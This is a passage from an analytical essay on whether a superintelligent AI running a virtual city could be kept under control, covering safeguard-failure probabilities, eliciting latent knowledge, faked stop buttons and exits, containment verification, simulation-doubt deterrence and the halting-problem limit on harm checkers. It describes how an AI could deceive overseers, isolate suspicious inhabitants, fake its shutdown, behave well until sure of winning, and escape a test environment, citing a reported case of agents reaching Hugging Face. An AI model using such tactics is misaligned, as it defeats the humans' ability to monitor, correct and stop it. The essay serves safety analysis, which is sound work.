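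That is a textbook instrumental goal, and nobody had put it in the instructions. But the agents didn't behave like self-preserving individuals, since some gave up their own working environments to pass data to others. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames humans for this kind of behaviour. He says OpenAI was in such a hurry to do well on a hacking test that it did the equivalent of letting experimental self-driving cars loose on a motorway to see whether one got through. He may be right about the negligence, but premise 2 is about why the agents tried to get out, which negligence doesn't explain.

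### Gorillas, and whether intelligence is power

Russell compares humans living with superintelligent machines to gorillas living with humans. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but the human line became more intelligent, and now the survival of gorillas depends on what humans decide, although a gorilla is much stronger than a person. This happened without a war, and few of the people who cleared the gorillas' forests had anything against them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with such machines.

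The comparison with gorillas and humans illustrates how little strength and goodwill help the less capable side, but it has gaps as an argument. Gorillas didn't design humans, test them in a laboratory or own the building they lived in. A human alone in the forest with an angry gorilla would also be in serious danger, despite being more intelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their strongest objection on that last point. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans owe their power to technology. People thousands of years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power. On this view, a more intelligent AI isn't automatically more powerful, and people who use AI as a tool gain power too. Whether an AI can do harm depends on what its owners connect it to. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor ordinary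 engineering and security methods, such as giving a system only the access its job needs and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly hold that intelligence alone does not make an AI dangerous. Their conditions for an AI to threaten humanity on its own include autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards, as well as capability.

The obvious reply is that humans have spears and chainsaws because they were able to invent them and teach one another to use them. An intelligent system can also gain access, by finding a flaw in the software or persuading whoever controls it. The agents in OpenAI's exercise reached Hugging Face even though they weren't supposed to be able to. More often, people grant access because a capable system is more useful with it, and anyone who put an AI in charge of a whole city would have given it a lot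 of access.

This leaves premise 3 weaker than it sounded, because a vast gap in capability doesn't let an AI defeat every measure people take. An AI with no way to act on the physical world can't reconnect a power cable that someone has cut, however intelligent it is. But the gap does threaten every safeguard that depends at some point on a person judging correctly, and most safeguards do. Somebody has to decide to cut the cable, and the AI could deceive that person, persuade them or keep them busy. Aguirre's definition of meaningful control includes emergency shutdown, but also understanding the AI, changing its goals, setting limits on its behaviour and overriding its decisions. An AI could defeat the last four in this way even if the shutdown switch still worked.

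### A safeguard that works 999 days in 1,000

If premise 3 holds only some of the time, the outcome depends on how often it holds and on what happens afterwards. Suppose a safeguard has a 0.999 chance of holding on any given day, independent of other days. Its chance of holding for n days in a row is 0.999^n, which is about 0.69 for one year and 0.03 for ten. It is more likely than not to fail within two years. To have a 99 percent chance of lasting ten years, its daily chance of failure could be no more than about 1 in 360,000.

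This kind of calculation supports Yampolskiy's demand for complete certainty, but it assumes that failures are independent and that the first one is final. Changing either assumption greatly changes the result.

| Assumption | Still in control after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails one day in 1,000, and the first failure is permanent | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| The safeguard has a 1 in 10 chance of a hidden flaw; if flawed it fails one day in 100, otherwise never | 0.90 | 0.90 |
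| Two independent safeguards, each failing one day in 1,000 and mended overnight; control is lost only if both fail on the same day | 0.9996 | 0.996 |
| The same two safeguards, but one failure in ten takes both down together | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| One safeguard, but people catch and reverse nine failures in ten | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| One safeguard, but people catch and reverse 99 failures in 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 |

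Survival is more likely when a safeguard's failures on different days are correlated. In the second row, the risk on the first day is still one in 1,000, but it all comes from the possibility that the safeguard was bad to begin with. If it was good, it stays good, so the chance of survival barely falls after the first year. Correlation between two safeguards reduces the chance of survival, because two safeguards with a common weakness give much less protection than two independent ones, and closer to what one would give alone. Rost's worry about safeguards that fail together applies here, since an AI that can mislead the person watching one safeguard can probably mislead the person watching the other.

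The daily risk of losing control could also change over time. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every year as people learn from experience, the chance of never losing control is about 0.48. If it instead doubles every year because the AI improves faster than the people controlling it, the chance of keeping control for three years is about 0.08.

All these figures rest on the assumption that failures are accidental, but premise 3 describes an opponent. In the second row, a year without incident cuts the chance of a hidden flaw from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 350 only if the AI would have exposed the flaw as soon as it could. An AI of the kind Bostrom described, which behaves well until it is sure of winning, would cause no incidents that year whether or not the safeguard was sound.

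The natural objection to premise 4 is that people can catch failures while they are small, as engineers have done to make many dangerous technologies safer. The July incident is a partial example. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. People recovered, investigated and published what they had learned, even though control had failed permanently on the first day by the standard of the first row.

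They also took a week after the attack ended to identify the culprit, and it was the victim who disclosed the attack publicly. A more capable attacker could have used that week. Yampolskiy would add that recovering from a limited system is weak evidence about the hardest case, where he expects only one chance. But he doesn't show that the first failure to control a superintelligence must be final. The last two rows show how much this matters, because reversing 99 failures in 100 improves people's prospects more than making the safeguard ten times as reliable.

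Recovery is possible only if people notice that something has gone wrong and their equipment still responds to their commands. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse prevention and recovery as separate lines of defence, but they caution that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, a failure that disabled the operators' monitoring could also prevent them from discovering that anything needed repair.

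## What running the world adds to the argument

People usually keep something under control in four steps. They notice a problem, agree on what to do about it, act, and leave if that fails. For example, tenants with a bad landlord notice the damp, talk to their neighbours, withhold the rent, and eventually move out.

According to the argument from superior capability, an AI would defeat these steps by outthinking the people who take them. An AI that runs the world also controls the computers that the inhabitants need for every step, including to see, talk, press buttons and look for the exit. It could therefore block some of the steps even if it were no smarter than a human. This makes premise 3, that the AI could defeat whatever people did to stop it, easier to believe. It doesn't support premise 2, because the AI would still need a reason to block anyone.

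### Noticing a problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the first difficulty that needs no virtual world. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. It predicts what a camera would show under each of many possible plans. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Some plans stop a robber, but others let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The videos look the same, so people approve of them equally.

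The AI has the missing information, because it could predict the video only by working out that somebody would tamper with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report what it knows that the camera doesn't show. ARC, the research organisation that published the work, calls this an open problem central to alignment.

The obvious method is to ask the AI questions, after training it on simple cases in which people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different ways of answering would get full marks in training. An AI could translate what it knows into terms that people understand, or it could work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that. The two methods give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but when a deception is too good for people to spot, only the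 second reports that the diamond is safe. If the trainers ever made a mistake, training would favour the second method, because it would give the same wrong answer as the trainers.

This doesn't prove that training would produce the wrong kind of answer, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which kind it would produce. In December 2021 they were optimistic and hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. A solution would help the inhabitants of the virtual city a great deal, because they could then find out what the AI was doing by asking it.

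The other obvious remedy is to add more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They also think something has gone wrong if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

In the vault example, somebody can check that the diamond is there by walking in and picking it up. In the virtual city, an inhabitant who walks into a vault sees a room that the AI drew and feels a stone whose weight the AI chose. The Gradient Institute warned in *Caution* that AI systems in such a world could control everything a person sees, hears and touches. The harms that inhabitants most need to know about may also be outside the city. The AI might be neglecting their bodies, or copying itself to computers on another continent.

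If the inhabitants plan a test of the AI by discussing it inside the virtual world, the AI could learn of the test in advance and fake the result. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a reply to a *New York Times* article that warned against experiments to find out whether our own universe is a simulation, in case the simulators took offence and ended it. He argues that simulators who could watch everything would have read the *New York Times*, so they would know about the experiment years in advance and could fake its result.

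Bostrom (2001) suggests in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that an advanced simulator could keep track of what every person believed at every moment. When someone was about to look through a microscope, it could fill in the detail they would see. If someone noticed an anomaly anyway, it could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene in a way that avoided the problem.

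Bostrom imagined a civilisation with planet-sized computers simulating the whole mental history of humankind. Simulating a single city would take much less computing power. However, the AI can edit and rerun only minds that run on the computer. The minds of visitors and residents are outside it, so the AI can only watch their behaviour and guess what they suspect. If an uploaded person notices a problem, the AI can undo this by editing or rerunning their mind.

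### What an independent witness is worth

Suppose the inhabitants think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is hiding a harm, such as the neglect of some inhabitants' bodies. They ask for a report, and the AI writes "all is well". It would write that whether or not it was hiding the harm, so the report is no evidence, and the inhabitants should still think the chance is 10 percent. A longer report with photographs wouldn't help, because the AI makes the photographs too.

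Now suppose that a nurse in the physical world can look at the bodies and tell the inhabitants what she finds, through an independent channel. She isn't especially good at this. When all is well, she says so with probability 0.95 and raises a false alarm the rest of the time. When there is a harm, she misses it half the time, so she says "all is well" with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a harm after she says "all is well":

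(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.905 ≈ 0.055

If the nurse raises no alarm, the inhabitants' suspicion falls from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent. If she raises the alarm, it rises to about 53 percent. Even though she misses half of all harms, her report is far more useful than the AI's because what she says depends on what has happened to the bodies.

The outcome depends on how her words reach the city. If they pass through the AI, it could deliver her false alarms unchanged and rewrite the true ones.

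| Source of the report | Chance of "all is well" when it is true | Chance of "all is well" when there is a harm | Chance of a harm after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI writes it | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| The nurse, through an independent channel | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Two such nurses who work independently and agree | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| One nurse, but the AI has an even chance of being able to rewrite a true alarm | 0.95 | 0.75 | 8.1% |
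| One nurse, but the AI rewrites every true alarm | 0.95 | 1 | 10.5% |

In the last row, a harm is slightly more likely after the inhabitants hear "all is well" than before. Worse, every alarm that reaches them is false, so they would learn to ignore the nurse.

The inhabitants also can't tell from inside the city which row they are in. A visitor can find out by taking off her headset and phoning the nurse, and she can check her own body without help. A resident depends on the channel being as independent as the builders promised. An uploaded person has no body for the nurse to inspect, so she would need a witness who could examine the computers and understand what they were doing to her.

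### Agreeing on what to do

An AI that carries every conversation in a virtual city could keep residents from speaking up against it without persuading anyone or making a false statement. Suppose forty of a hundred residents privately suspect the AI, and each would speak up if she knew that at least twenty others agreed. In a physical town, they would find one another in the pub. In the virtual city, the AI could drop some messages and delay others so that each suspicious resident hears of only five more. Each would then conclude that hardly anyone shares her worry, and nobody would speak up.

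The AI could also add artificial participants to public debate. In *Apocalypse now*, a short opinion piece on AI and the metaverse, Hellström and Bensch (2022) ask how people can ensure that the discussion of AI's dangers takes place between real people. They call the question humorous but serious, and add that an artificial avatar could have written their article. A public meeting in the city might contain 20 human inhabitants and 180 characters run by the AI, with all the characters acting reasonable and slightly bored by the subject.

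None of this would be necessary if the AI could persuade people by argument alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes and without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

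The human side included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 6.9 for the canvassers, 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, and about 13 for the AI systems. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

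In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and an AI increased them by 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much it wrote. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very bad at telling when the other side was making things up.

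These results are far from showing that an AI could persuade a city that suspects it. The conversations were between strangers, in text, and most were about policies that few people feel strongly about. When the researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

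The AI in the city would talk to the same people every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. That question matters more for the city than anything they measured. Holding the AI to human speed looks like an easy safeguard, but somebody other than the AI would have to enforce it. The tie at human speed also comes from tests of systems available in 2025 and 2026, which were far from superintelligent.

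A superintelligence that ran the city would also have an unusually good place to practise influencing people. Hellström and Bensch point out that an AI that only studies old data has trouble telling causes from coincidences. For example, a shop's ice-cream sales and electricity use both rise on hot days, but the shopkeeper can leave the lights on and see that this doesn't sell more ice cream. A virtual world would let an AI run experiments of this kind on people. It could send artificial characters into a meeting, vary their arguments, and record which arguments convinced which sorts of people. It would learn which actions produce which effects, and it could use that knowledge in the physical world too.

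Hellström and Bensch think an AI could gain dangerous amounts of power like this long before it matched human intelligence in general. They support this with an imagined story rather than data, and the story depends on people handing over considerable authority. Their narrower point about experiments seems right to me only for a world whose operator can vary almost everything, as the AI can in the hypothetical city. It could change the weather, the seating and the speaker's face one at a time, and run the experiment again the next day.

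Visitors can easily check on the AI by meeting outside the virtual world, in a café for example. There they can compare what they saw and said, and discover that one of them never received the other's message. They could also agree on a list of passwords, so that each would know the other was really there in the virtual world. But the AI could still pass on a password and change the rest of the message. Residents and uploaded people can't make these checks, because the AI runs every place where they could meet.

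### Pressing the stop button

Perhaps the inhabitants manage to agree anyway, and they go to press the large red stop button that the builders put in the main square. The button is an entry in the city's records with a picture attached. When someone presses it, the computers register that her hand and the button are in the same place, and then they follow whatever rule applies. If the AI writes the rules, the button works only if the AI chooses to honour it, so the inhabitants still have to trust the AI's intentions, which the button was meant to make unnecessary.

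Monthly drills wouldn't settle the matter, because an AI that was biding its time would obey the button in every drill.

The builders could do better by connecting the button to a circuit that cuts the power, with fixed program code that the AI can't alter to register the press. The university design in which ordinary code decides whether a door is locked shows that this sort of division is possible. The button would then be a real stop button, though it would amount to a remote version of the operators' power switch, and the AI could still interfere with the inhabitants' end of it. If the AI draws the square, it can leave the button out or display a copy that isn't connected to anything. It could also fake its own shutdown and pretend that a different system had taken over.

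A button in the physical world avoids these tricks if the person can reach it with her own hand. A visitor already has one on her headset, though it stops only her own visit. A resident who wears a headset and can still move her arms might keep a lever beside the bed and find it by touch. If a brain-computer interface has replaced her sense of touch, she can't be sure she is holding the lever. An uploaded person has no physical hand, so she must ask someone else to act for her, and the AI delivers that message.

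People in a physical city can also strike until the government gives in. Strikes have brought down governments, but they work only against rulers who need the workers.

### Leaving

On an ordinary headset, people can believe they have left a program when they haven't. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inception Attacks*, asked 27 people to use some everyday virtual reality apps. When the participants left one of the apps, they saw an imitation of the headset's home screen that was running inside the researchers' own program. Twenty-six showed no sign of suspicion. The other, a virtual reality expert, said the matter would have been worth investigating if this had not been a study. All 27 then entered their university ID in a fake web browser. After the researchers explained the trick, about half the participants remembered small oddities, which nearly all of them had put down to the usual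 glitches.

In a second study, 12 people talked to an interviewer in a virtual cabin. Halfway through, the researchers replaced her live questions with recordings. Ten people suspected nothing. The other two knew the interviewer well. One had asked her to clarify a question and got no answer, and the other found her strangely indifferent.

These studies were small, and their participants had no reason to be on guard. The inhabitants of the city would be warier if they already distrusted the AI. On the other hand, a handful of academics built these imitations for a consumer headset. Yang and colleagues recommend regular restarts as one defence, since a restart ends the deception until the program starts again. Every participant could also have taken the more drastic step of lifting the headset, which would have shown them the laboratory.

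The visitors' great advantage is that they can leave the virtual city by moving their own hands in the physical world. Nothing in the city can prevent this, although the AI may give them reasons to stay a little longer.

If the AI relays a resident's request to be disconnected and also runs the machines that tend her body, then the AI decides whether she leaves. It could refuse, or it could pretend to agree and show her a simulated clinic with a kind nurse and a view of a car park. After ten years in the city, she might have forgotten which small details to check to tell whether the clinic was real. A resident who had been fooled once could also reasonably doubt a real clinic later.

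Uploaded people are in the worst position. Even if someone outside is willing to run an uploaded person on other computers, a faithful copy of her has to arrive there. If the AI makes the copy, it could alter her on the way, and she couldn't detect this by searching her memory, because the AI could alter that too. It might also keep the original running in the city while telling everyone that she had gone. Or it could use the power Bostrom described to remove her wish to leave. A guaranteed right to leave would help her only if somebody other than the AI could enforce it.

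### Why a virtual world could be easier to control

The AI's position looks overwhelming only from inside the virtual city. Operators might well prefer this AI to an equally capable one that ran a physical city, with real power stations and factories. The virtual city's storms can't flood the building that contains its computers. Unless the AI has found some way to act outside the virtual world, its power over the harbour doesn't help it stop a person from cutting off the electricity.

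Operators routinely close virtual worlds. PC Gamer's *Another nail in the Metaverse coffin* reported that in March 2026 Meta emailed its users to say the headset version of Horizon Worlds, its social virtual world, would shut in June. Within days Meta partly reversed this decision, saying it would drop only the worlds built with its newer software, according to Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*. Meta did not need its users' agreement for either decision. Horizon Worlds had no superintelligent AI that could object, but the episode shows how much power an operator has over a world that people only visit.

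Visitors also take information out of the virtual world. If a hundred of them go home each evening and talk, the AI has to keep its stories consistent without hearing their conversations. Visitors can also carry messages for the residents. The AI could show a visitor an imitation of the sister she came to see, but the second experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a sister is the person most likely to notice.

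The third advantage is that operators can record a virtual world far more completely than anyone could record a physical one. In a system like MultiGen, where the world consists of a map and a list of positions, they could save the state at noon and every input after it. If they also recorded the details the AI invented, they could replay the same hour on separate machines. They could then compare the picture each person received with the shared state and find, for example, that the AI had shown one woman empty water where there was a boat.

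The recording is useful only if the AI can't alter it. Otherwise it is no better than the AI's own report and belongs with it in the first row of the table. Even an unaltered recording would show what the AI did but not why. If operators reran an hour that included uploaded people, those people would go through it again, which might be a serious wrong if the hour had been a bad one. Reading the saved record avoids that problem but still gives a company a complete account of everyone's private life.

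People would also have to review what happens in the world. A city of a million inhabitants produces a million hours of experience every hour, and 1,000 auditors who each follow one inhabitant would see a thousandth of it. Suppose the inhabitants are chosen at random in a way the AI can't predict. If the AI deceived one person for an hour, the chance that an auditor was watching would be 1 in 1,000. If it deceived 1,000 people for an hour each, the chance that at least one auditor was watching would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at finding widespread abuse than at protecting any one person, and they do neither if the auditors can't recognise abuse when they see it. Other AI systems could review the rest, if people had grounds to trust them.

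### How dependence weakens the operators' switch

The operators' off switch is the best of these advantages, but it loses much of its value as people come to depend on the city. In Hellström and Bensch's story, an AI ends up in charge of salaries, credit cards and electricity. People can still pull the plug, but they hesitate because they can't predict what would happen.

A rough calculation shows how quickly hesitation can become reasonable. Suppose the suspected harm would kill everyone in the city, switching off would certainly prevent it, and only deaths count. The operators should then switch off if the chance of the harm is greater than the share of people that switching off would kill.

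| Who is in the city | Share who die if the operators switch it off | Chance of the harm that justifies switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | None | Any |
| Residents, with nurses standing by | 1 in 100 | More than 1% |
| Residents, after most of the nurses have left | Half | More than 50% |
| Uploaded people, with a recent copy that the AI can't reach | None, though they lose the time since the copy | Almost any |
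| Uploaded people, with no copy | All | None is high enough |

With visitors, the operators' original suspicion of 10 percent is already above the threshold, so they don't need the nurse's opinion. With residents whose carers have mostly gone, they need stronger evidence. The nurse's alarm would raise their suspicion to 53 percent, which is only just above the threshold, and she misses half of all harms. Dependence therefore increases the operators' need for good information, but most of their information still comes from the AI.

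I would not put much weight on the exact thresholds. People may think some kinds of life in the city are worse than death, and operators will feel differently about pressing a switch that kills thousands than about failing to press it. These considerations shift the thresholds in opposite directions.

The city can move down the table through passive loss of control, without any hostile act by the AI. A visitor takes a job there, later stays through the week, and eventually gives up her flat. Keeping nurses on standby for people like her would be expensive and would look pointless in any year when nothing went wrong. For uploaded people, the equivalent is a second set of computers, a recent copy of everyone, and staff who know how to start the backup system without the AI's help.

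## Containment, and the proof that it cannot be guaranteed

Containment is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AI's goals. If the AI that runs the harbour city has no connection to a physical town's waterworks, it can't poison the town, however clever or malicious it is. The argument from superior capability assumes that an AI far more capable than people can defeat whatever they do to stop it. Good containment would make the contest more like noughts and crosses, where extra ability doesn't help.

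Engineers in other fields already rely on safeguards of this kind. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when the operators lose active control, whatever caused the fault. Moon and Varshney want a similar safeguard for AI agents, so they let the agent affect the outside world only by sending a few fixed types of request to ordinary software, which accepts or rejects each one.

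Moon and Varshney's proof assumes nothing about the AI except that it might send any request at any time. They first describe an idealised version of the software in which no request can produce a forbidden effect. They then prove that every step the real software takes matches a step in the idealised version. Since the two match at the start, they still match after every request, so no sequence of requests can produce a forbidden effect, however clever the AI is. They did this for PocketFlow, a small existing framework for building AI agents, and had a computer check the proof.

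The guarantee holds only if everything the AI can do to the outside world passes through the verified software. Moon and Varshney assume this and leave faults in the hardware and operating system to other safeguards. In 2026 several AI developers reported that agents they were testing had reached systems outside the test, so this assumption needs to be checked. The proof also doesn't cover lies or persuasion, so an AI proven never to open a floodgate might still talk an engineer into opening one.

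### A sealed world for the AI

In a 2009 talk and a 2010 paper, more than a decade before *Reality+*, Chalmers proposed that people should first develop advanced AI inside a simulated world. The AI could act freely there without directly affecting anyone outside. Its makers could observe it in many settings before deciding whether to give it access to the physical world.

*the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, lists his maxims: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. The red pill is the way out of the simulation in *The Matrix*. External input is risky because an AI that had read human books could learn how people think, and then do whatever would make them let it out.

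Chalmers also saw the main problem, which is that people build an AI to use it or learn from it, and as soon as they look inside the sealed world, information comes out and affects them. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". Suppose an AI in a sealed world discovers a cure for malaria. People will go on dying of malaria unless the cure gets out, but if it does, the AI has influenced what doctors inject into their patients, and somebody has to check that it really is a cure.

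Some proposals limit what humans can observe without cutting off observation entirely. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running unobserved and collect statistics at the end. He thinks simulations are most likely to leak when they are observed. Yampolskiy has suggested limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possible messages (2^20 = 1,048,576). The AI could use them to pick one drug from a long list, but it could not give much of an argument for taking it.

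Chalmers doubted that any simulated world could hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He thought confinement was useful mainly for weaker systems, which people could study for a while with less risk. He was also unsure about Yampolskiy's view that a confined AI should never be released, even if people have reason to think it benign. He replied that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

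Putting an AI in charge of the harbour city would be a release of this kind. The builders could follow Chalmers's advice and first test the AI in a sealed copy of the city with simulated inhabitants. But crude inhabitants would make the test poor, and very realistic ones might be conscious, so the builders would then be experimenting on people. The AI might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

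### When people are inside the seal

The shared city reverses Chalmers's arrangement, which put the AI inside a simulated world and kept people out. Here the people are inside, and the AI runs the world around them. It needs constant input from them. To show a visitor the harbour, for example, it has to track where she is looking. Visitors also take whatever it has told them home every evening. The AI can't run the city slowly either, at least for visitors and residents, who expect the sea to move at its usual speed.

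If a headset receives 50 million bits a second, the AI sends it the equivalent of twenty yes-or-no answers in less than half a millionth of a second. Nearly all of this data describes boats and water, but the AI chooses every bit, and no auditor could work out how each one affects a visitor's opinions.

The operators therefore can't seal the AI off from people's minds, but they can seal it off from much else. They could connect the city's computers only to the inhabitants' equipment and to their own monitors. Each line could carry pictures and sound in one direction and movement and speech in the other, and verified software could reject anything in the wrong format. This would make it much harder for the AI to attack computers elsewhere.

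The operators could also separate the city from the machinery that keeps residents alive. A feeding pump could follow a fixed program set by a nurse and take no instructions from the city. The lever that disconnects a resident could work the same way. The operators could also keep control of the power supply and prevent the AI from getting robots, money or more computers, though it might still learn to make better use of the computers it had.

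Uploaded people are harder to protect because they run on the same computers as the city, but their minds could run elsewhere. Chalmers discusses simulated worlds in which one process runs the environment and a separate process runs the inhabitants' minds. If the builders put uploaded minds on separate machines, run by someone other than the AI, and let the AI exchange only perceptions and actions with those minds, it could no longer edit their memories or rerun parts of their lives.

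| Inhabitants | What an unsealed AI could do to them | What it could still do after sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | Deceive and persuade them, and attack computers they rely on at home | Deceive and persuade them until they go home |
| Residents | Deceive and persuade them, neglect their bodies, and refuse to disconnect them | Deceive and persuade them all day |
| Uploaded people on the AI's computers | Deceive, edit, copy or delete them | The same |
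| Uploaded people on separate computers | Deceive and persuade them, and attack the computers they run on | Deceive and persuade them all day |

This is a substantial improvement, though even a perfect seal around the building mainly protects the people outside it. Similarly, Yampolskiy hopes that a failure would stay inside one simulated universe, but that would do little to protect the people living there.

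The seals also make the AI less useful. An AI that noticed a resident's heart trouble from the way she moved could save her life if it could adjust her medicine. After a few years without incident, somebody is bound to propose connecting the AI to the medical system, and the proposal will probably look humane. Operators who want to keep the seal will have to refuse, even though some residents may die as a result.

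### Keeping the AI unsure what is real

Some AI researchers hope that an AI they can't contain might still hold back if it doubted that its world was real. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this plan. Developers train the AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When they deploy it in the physical world, it may suspect that this is another simulation. It might then leave people alone for fear that its real makers are watching.

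Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would easily tell the physical world from a simulation, for three reasons. First, the physical world is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs. Evolved primates with factories could have produced an AI, but nothing in the computer game Minecraft could. Second, the physical world responds intelligently. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, people might respond with a billion trades within a day. Operators could not fake that many clever trades, though they could fake stupid ones. Third, the physical world seems to run on simple laws that cover everything in it, including the AI, while a simulation looks more like a video game with an AI attached.

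The AI that runs the city would have even more evidence about whether its situation was real, because its visitors arrive with news, gossip and memories from outside. To fake a million visitors, the operators would have to simulate a million people. But this AI would also know from its own work how convincing a false world can be, so it might reasonably wonder whether somebody was deceiving it the way it could deceive the residents.

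The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that the AI doesn't have to believe it is in a simulation. A small probability may be enough to restrain it if it has a lot to lose. Let seizing control be worth 1 to the AI if it succeeds and 0 if this turns out to be a test and its makers shut it down. Let behaving well be worth v in either case, and let p be the probability that this is a test. Seizing control is then worth 1 − p on average, so the AI does better to behave if

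p > 1 − v

If good behaviour gets the AI 99 percent of what it could have by taking over, even a 2 percent suspicion that it is being tested is enough to restrain it. If good behaviour gets it only 10 percent, it must be more than 90 percent sure that it is being tested. Doubt therefore works best on an AI that is already nearly satisfied, which is also the kind people have the least reason to fear.

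Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might always suspect that a more powerful being was simulating the whole universe, but they see no reason to think such a being would care what happened to humans. It might just as well punish the AI for sparing them. If q is the probability of that punishment, behaving well is worth v(1 − q). With v at 0.99 and p at 0.02, the AI behaves when q is zero, because 0.99 is more than 1 − p, or 0.98. If q is also 0.02, behaving is worth about 0.97, which is less than 0.98, so the AI seizes control.

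This objection is strong against imaginary beings outside the universe but much weaker against human developers, because an AI would know what they wanted from a test. The dispute therefore depends on whether the AI could rule out ordinary human testers. On that question the three reasons seem good, at least for a superintelligence in contact with a million people. A less capable AI might stay unsure for longer, but the operators would lose their protection once it settled the question, and they might not notice.

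Doubt can also make the AI's guards less reliable. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes a thought experiment in which a confined AI tells its guard that he is probably one of the many simulated people it is talking to. A guard with a physical body has decent reasons to ignore this. An uploaded person on the AI's own computers has much weaker reasons, because the AI really could be running copies of her. It would be unwise to give her sole control of any lock that held the AI.

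### Why no program can check every program

Containment would be simpler if the operators had a program that could read any other program and determine whether running it would harm anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no such program is possible. Their proof, available as a preprint since 2016, rests on a result that Alan Turing published in 1937.

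Turing's result concerns whether a program eventually finishes or runs for ever. Suppose a program called Halt could answer that question correctly for any program and any input. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If so, Contrary runs for ever; if not, it stops at once.

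When Contrary receives its own text as input, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will finish, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can do what Halt was supposed to do. Computer scientists call that task the halting problem, and they call such problems undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

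1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program R with any input D, and always reports correctly whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T finishes.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out an action that certainly harms humans.
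4. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T finishes.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a one-line example. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. Nobody has proved it, but no counterexample has been found below 4 × 10^18. If the program flooded the harbour instead of opening a safe, the inhabitants could read all of its code and still not know whether the flood would happen.

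Watching the program would reveal the flood if it came, but could never show that it won't come. Pérez-Acle proves that secrecy is even harder to check, because no checker can confirm every program that keeps a secret or every program that leaks one.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and could harm humans. Predicting what it will do would then require predicting what every program will do, which their theorem rules out.

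### What the proof leaves open

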